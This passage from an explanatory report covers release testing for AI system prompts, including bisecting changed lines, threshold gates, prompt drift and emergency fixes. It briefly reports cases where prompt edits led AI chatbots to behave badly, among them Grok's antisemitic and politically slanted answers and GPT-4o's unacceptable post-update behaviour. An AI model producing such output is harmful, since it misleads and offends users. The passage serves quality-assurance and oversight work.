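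The broader set of evaluations addresses the testing gap that let the length limit ship. But Anthropic did not say which evaluations it will run, how large a drop would block a change or how long a soak period lasts. The commitment also focuses on intelligence, so it is unclear whether a prompt line that made Claude ruder without affecting the code it writes would get a soak period, or whether the evaluations would detect the rudeness.

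xAI had announced a different set of controls in May 2025, after the "white genocide" incident. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. Grok's antisemitic outburst came less than two months later. Review can stop an unauthorized edit, but it may not stop a harmful line that looks innocent. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update is closer to what that case required: it said it would block launches over problems with behavior or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good.

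Testing every line separately may be impractical for a large revision. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 12 dated releases of the official Claude Sonnet prompt and found that each step added or removed 1,319 words on average. At 20 words per line, that is about 66 lines, and ablating each with the 12,000-answer battery would take around 800,000 answers. A developer could instead compare the whole old prompt with the whole new one. If a trait fails, they can revert half the changed lines, check whether the problem remains, and keep halving the set of lines that could be responsible. This finds one bad line among 64 in six rounds, but it can fail when two lines cause harm only together.

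### Which proposals researchers have tried

*From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda, identifies a basic problem for all release tests: answers differ from run to run, so testers must decide how much variation counts as a regression. Setting a margin for each trait solves this for one product, but no general standard exists. Several proposals use fixed minimum scores instead.

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, tried this on a marketing assistant before its public launch. Each new build had to meet minimum scores on five measures, including passing 95% of safety tests and citing evidence in 80% of the answers that needed it. Software approved builds that met every minimum, rejected those that scored below 70% of any minimum, and held the rest for human review. Over 38 runs, it approved 36 and rejected two, both because only half the answers that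 needed evidence cited it. Without that measure, it would have approved both. The largest test set, with 133 tests, took about 13 minutes to run.

The result supports testing many qualities, but both rejections came in the first two runs, so the study never showed the system catching a good build that had become worse. Fixed minimums are also a poor way to find side effects. For example, citations could fall from 100% to 81% of answers without delaying the release. A comparison with the previous version would reveal the drop.

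*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) gives an example closer to a one-line edit. When an update removed a firm policy reminder from a prompt, the rate of policy violations in a release test rose from 0 to 0.12, and the developers restored the old prompt. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose grouping tests by risk and setting a separate limit for each group. They ran the tests by hand, with 25 programming prompts on several Claude models. Database and login tasks were mostly stable, but structured data output often changed, and an overall average could hide that difference. They chose their limits by intuition and note that they have no principled way to tell whether the tests cover enough.

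In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the cost of testing by finding the tests most likely to reveal damage. They used 500 programming tasks and two revisions that developers had made to an agent's prompt. The first mainly changed the instructions for submitting finished work, and the share of tasks solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. The second changed how the agent issued commands, and the share rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, although the agent did worse on 12 of 60 groups of tasks.

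Their method groups tasks that the agent handled similarly before the change, runs one to four from each group on the new version, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have gotten worse. It found the affected groups sooner than testing them in random order. The number of affected groups may be inflated, because the method puts tasks that passed together in the same groups, and random variation on a second run would make some of those groups look worse. A developer could use a similar ranking to choose which traits to test first, but would need full results for the old prompt and records of earlier changes to train the ranking.

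### When the model or a hidden prompt changes

An approved line needs another test when the model changes. The blunt line might lower carefulness by 1 point on the current model and by 6 on its replacement, so the developer has to run the new model with and without the line. If the new model already gives direct answers without it, the developer can remove the line. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a similar practice of recording a separate baseline for each model before switching. Anthropic has also told its developers to restrict changes meant for one model to that model.

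Providers sometimes change models without notice. In Chishti and colleagues' trial, database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Either randomness or an update by the provider could explain this. To catch such changes, Chaitanya and Gundakaram test finished prompts daily. Over three weeks they ran 735 sets of tests on 35 business chatbots. Seven of the sets found failures, all of which the software repaired within 24 hours. They attribute the failures to changes in the model's behavior, but chance is hard to rule out without repeated runs on the same day. The tests also covered only whether chatbots followed procedures, such as verifying a customer's identity, and not traits such as hostility.

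Developers who build on someone else's product may also be adding to a prompt they can't see, as in the supply chain that Neumann and colleagues describe. For example, the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints didn't affect the plain API, but they did affect the Claude Agent SDK, which other developers use to build their own agents.

A small experiment suggests that edits to one part of a combined prompt can affect another. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, tested a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent that scores how well a candidate matches a job, from 1 to 5. Adding a job category meant to be irrelevant to a shared file of rules raised the average score by 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.31. Adding 200 lines about evaluating recipes, or changing only the formatting, had no clear effect. None of the agent's final recommendations changed, so checking only the recommendations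 would have missed the shift. The experiment used only 12 job descriptions, and the added category may have been relevant after all, because the scoring may have legitimately used the list of job categories.

Chaitanya and Gundakaram's software runs each chatbot's prompt together with the platform's own prompt, which is possible because they work for the company that runs the platform. Outside developers can only test through the live product, treating the hidden text as part of the setup. When they test new lines, they should also keep rerunning their unchanged prompt regularly. If its scores move beyond the noise floor, something upstream has probably changed, and they need to measure their lines again. A provider could make this much easier by versioning its hidden prompt and announcing changes, even if it kept the text secret.

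### Fixes that can't wait

Developers sometimes change a prompt within hours to stop a chatbot from causing harm, and a long release procedure could leave users exposed. In the GPT-4o case, waiting for a perfect prompt would have made things worse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and decided by Sunday that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm, while restoring the old model on Monday took about 24 hours.

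But an urgent fix can have side effects too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer as saying that the GPT-4o update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behavior. In July 2025, xAI responded to problems with Grok 4 by adding a line that told it to base its answers on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said it would monitor the results and adjust further. Such lines may not be harmless. The New York Times had found that Grok's answers moved to the right after xAI added other lines about independence, though xAI changed several lines at once.

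Writing the questions, checking the judge and agreeing on limits take much longer than running the tests, but a company can do all of that before an emergency. On the invented figures above, the first pass takes eight minutes and the full test takes less than four hours.

When a new line causes harm, the quickest safe response is usually to restore the last approved prompt, which needs no new wording. If that isn't possible, the developer can run the first pass, release a temporary fix and start the full test while the fix is live. The software should remove the fix after a set time, perhaps 48 hours, unless it has passed the full test or someone explicitly renews it.
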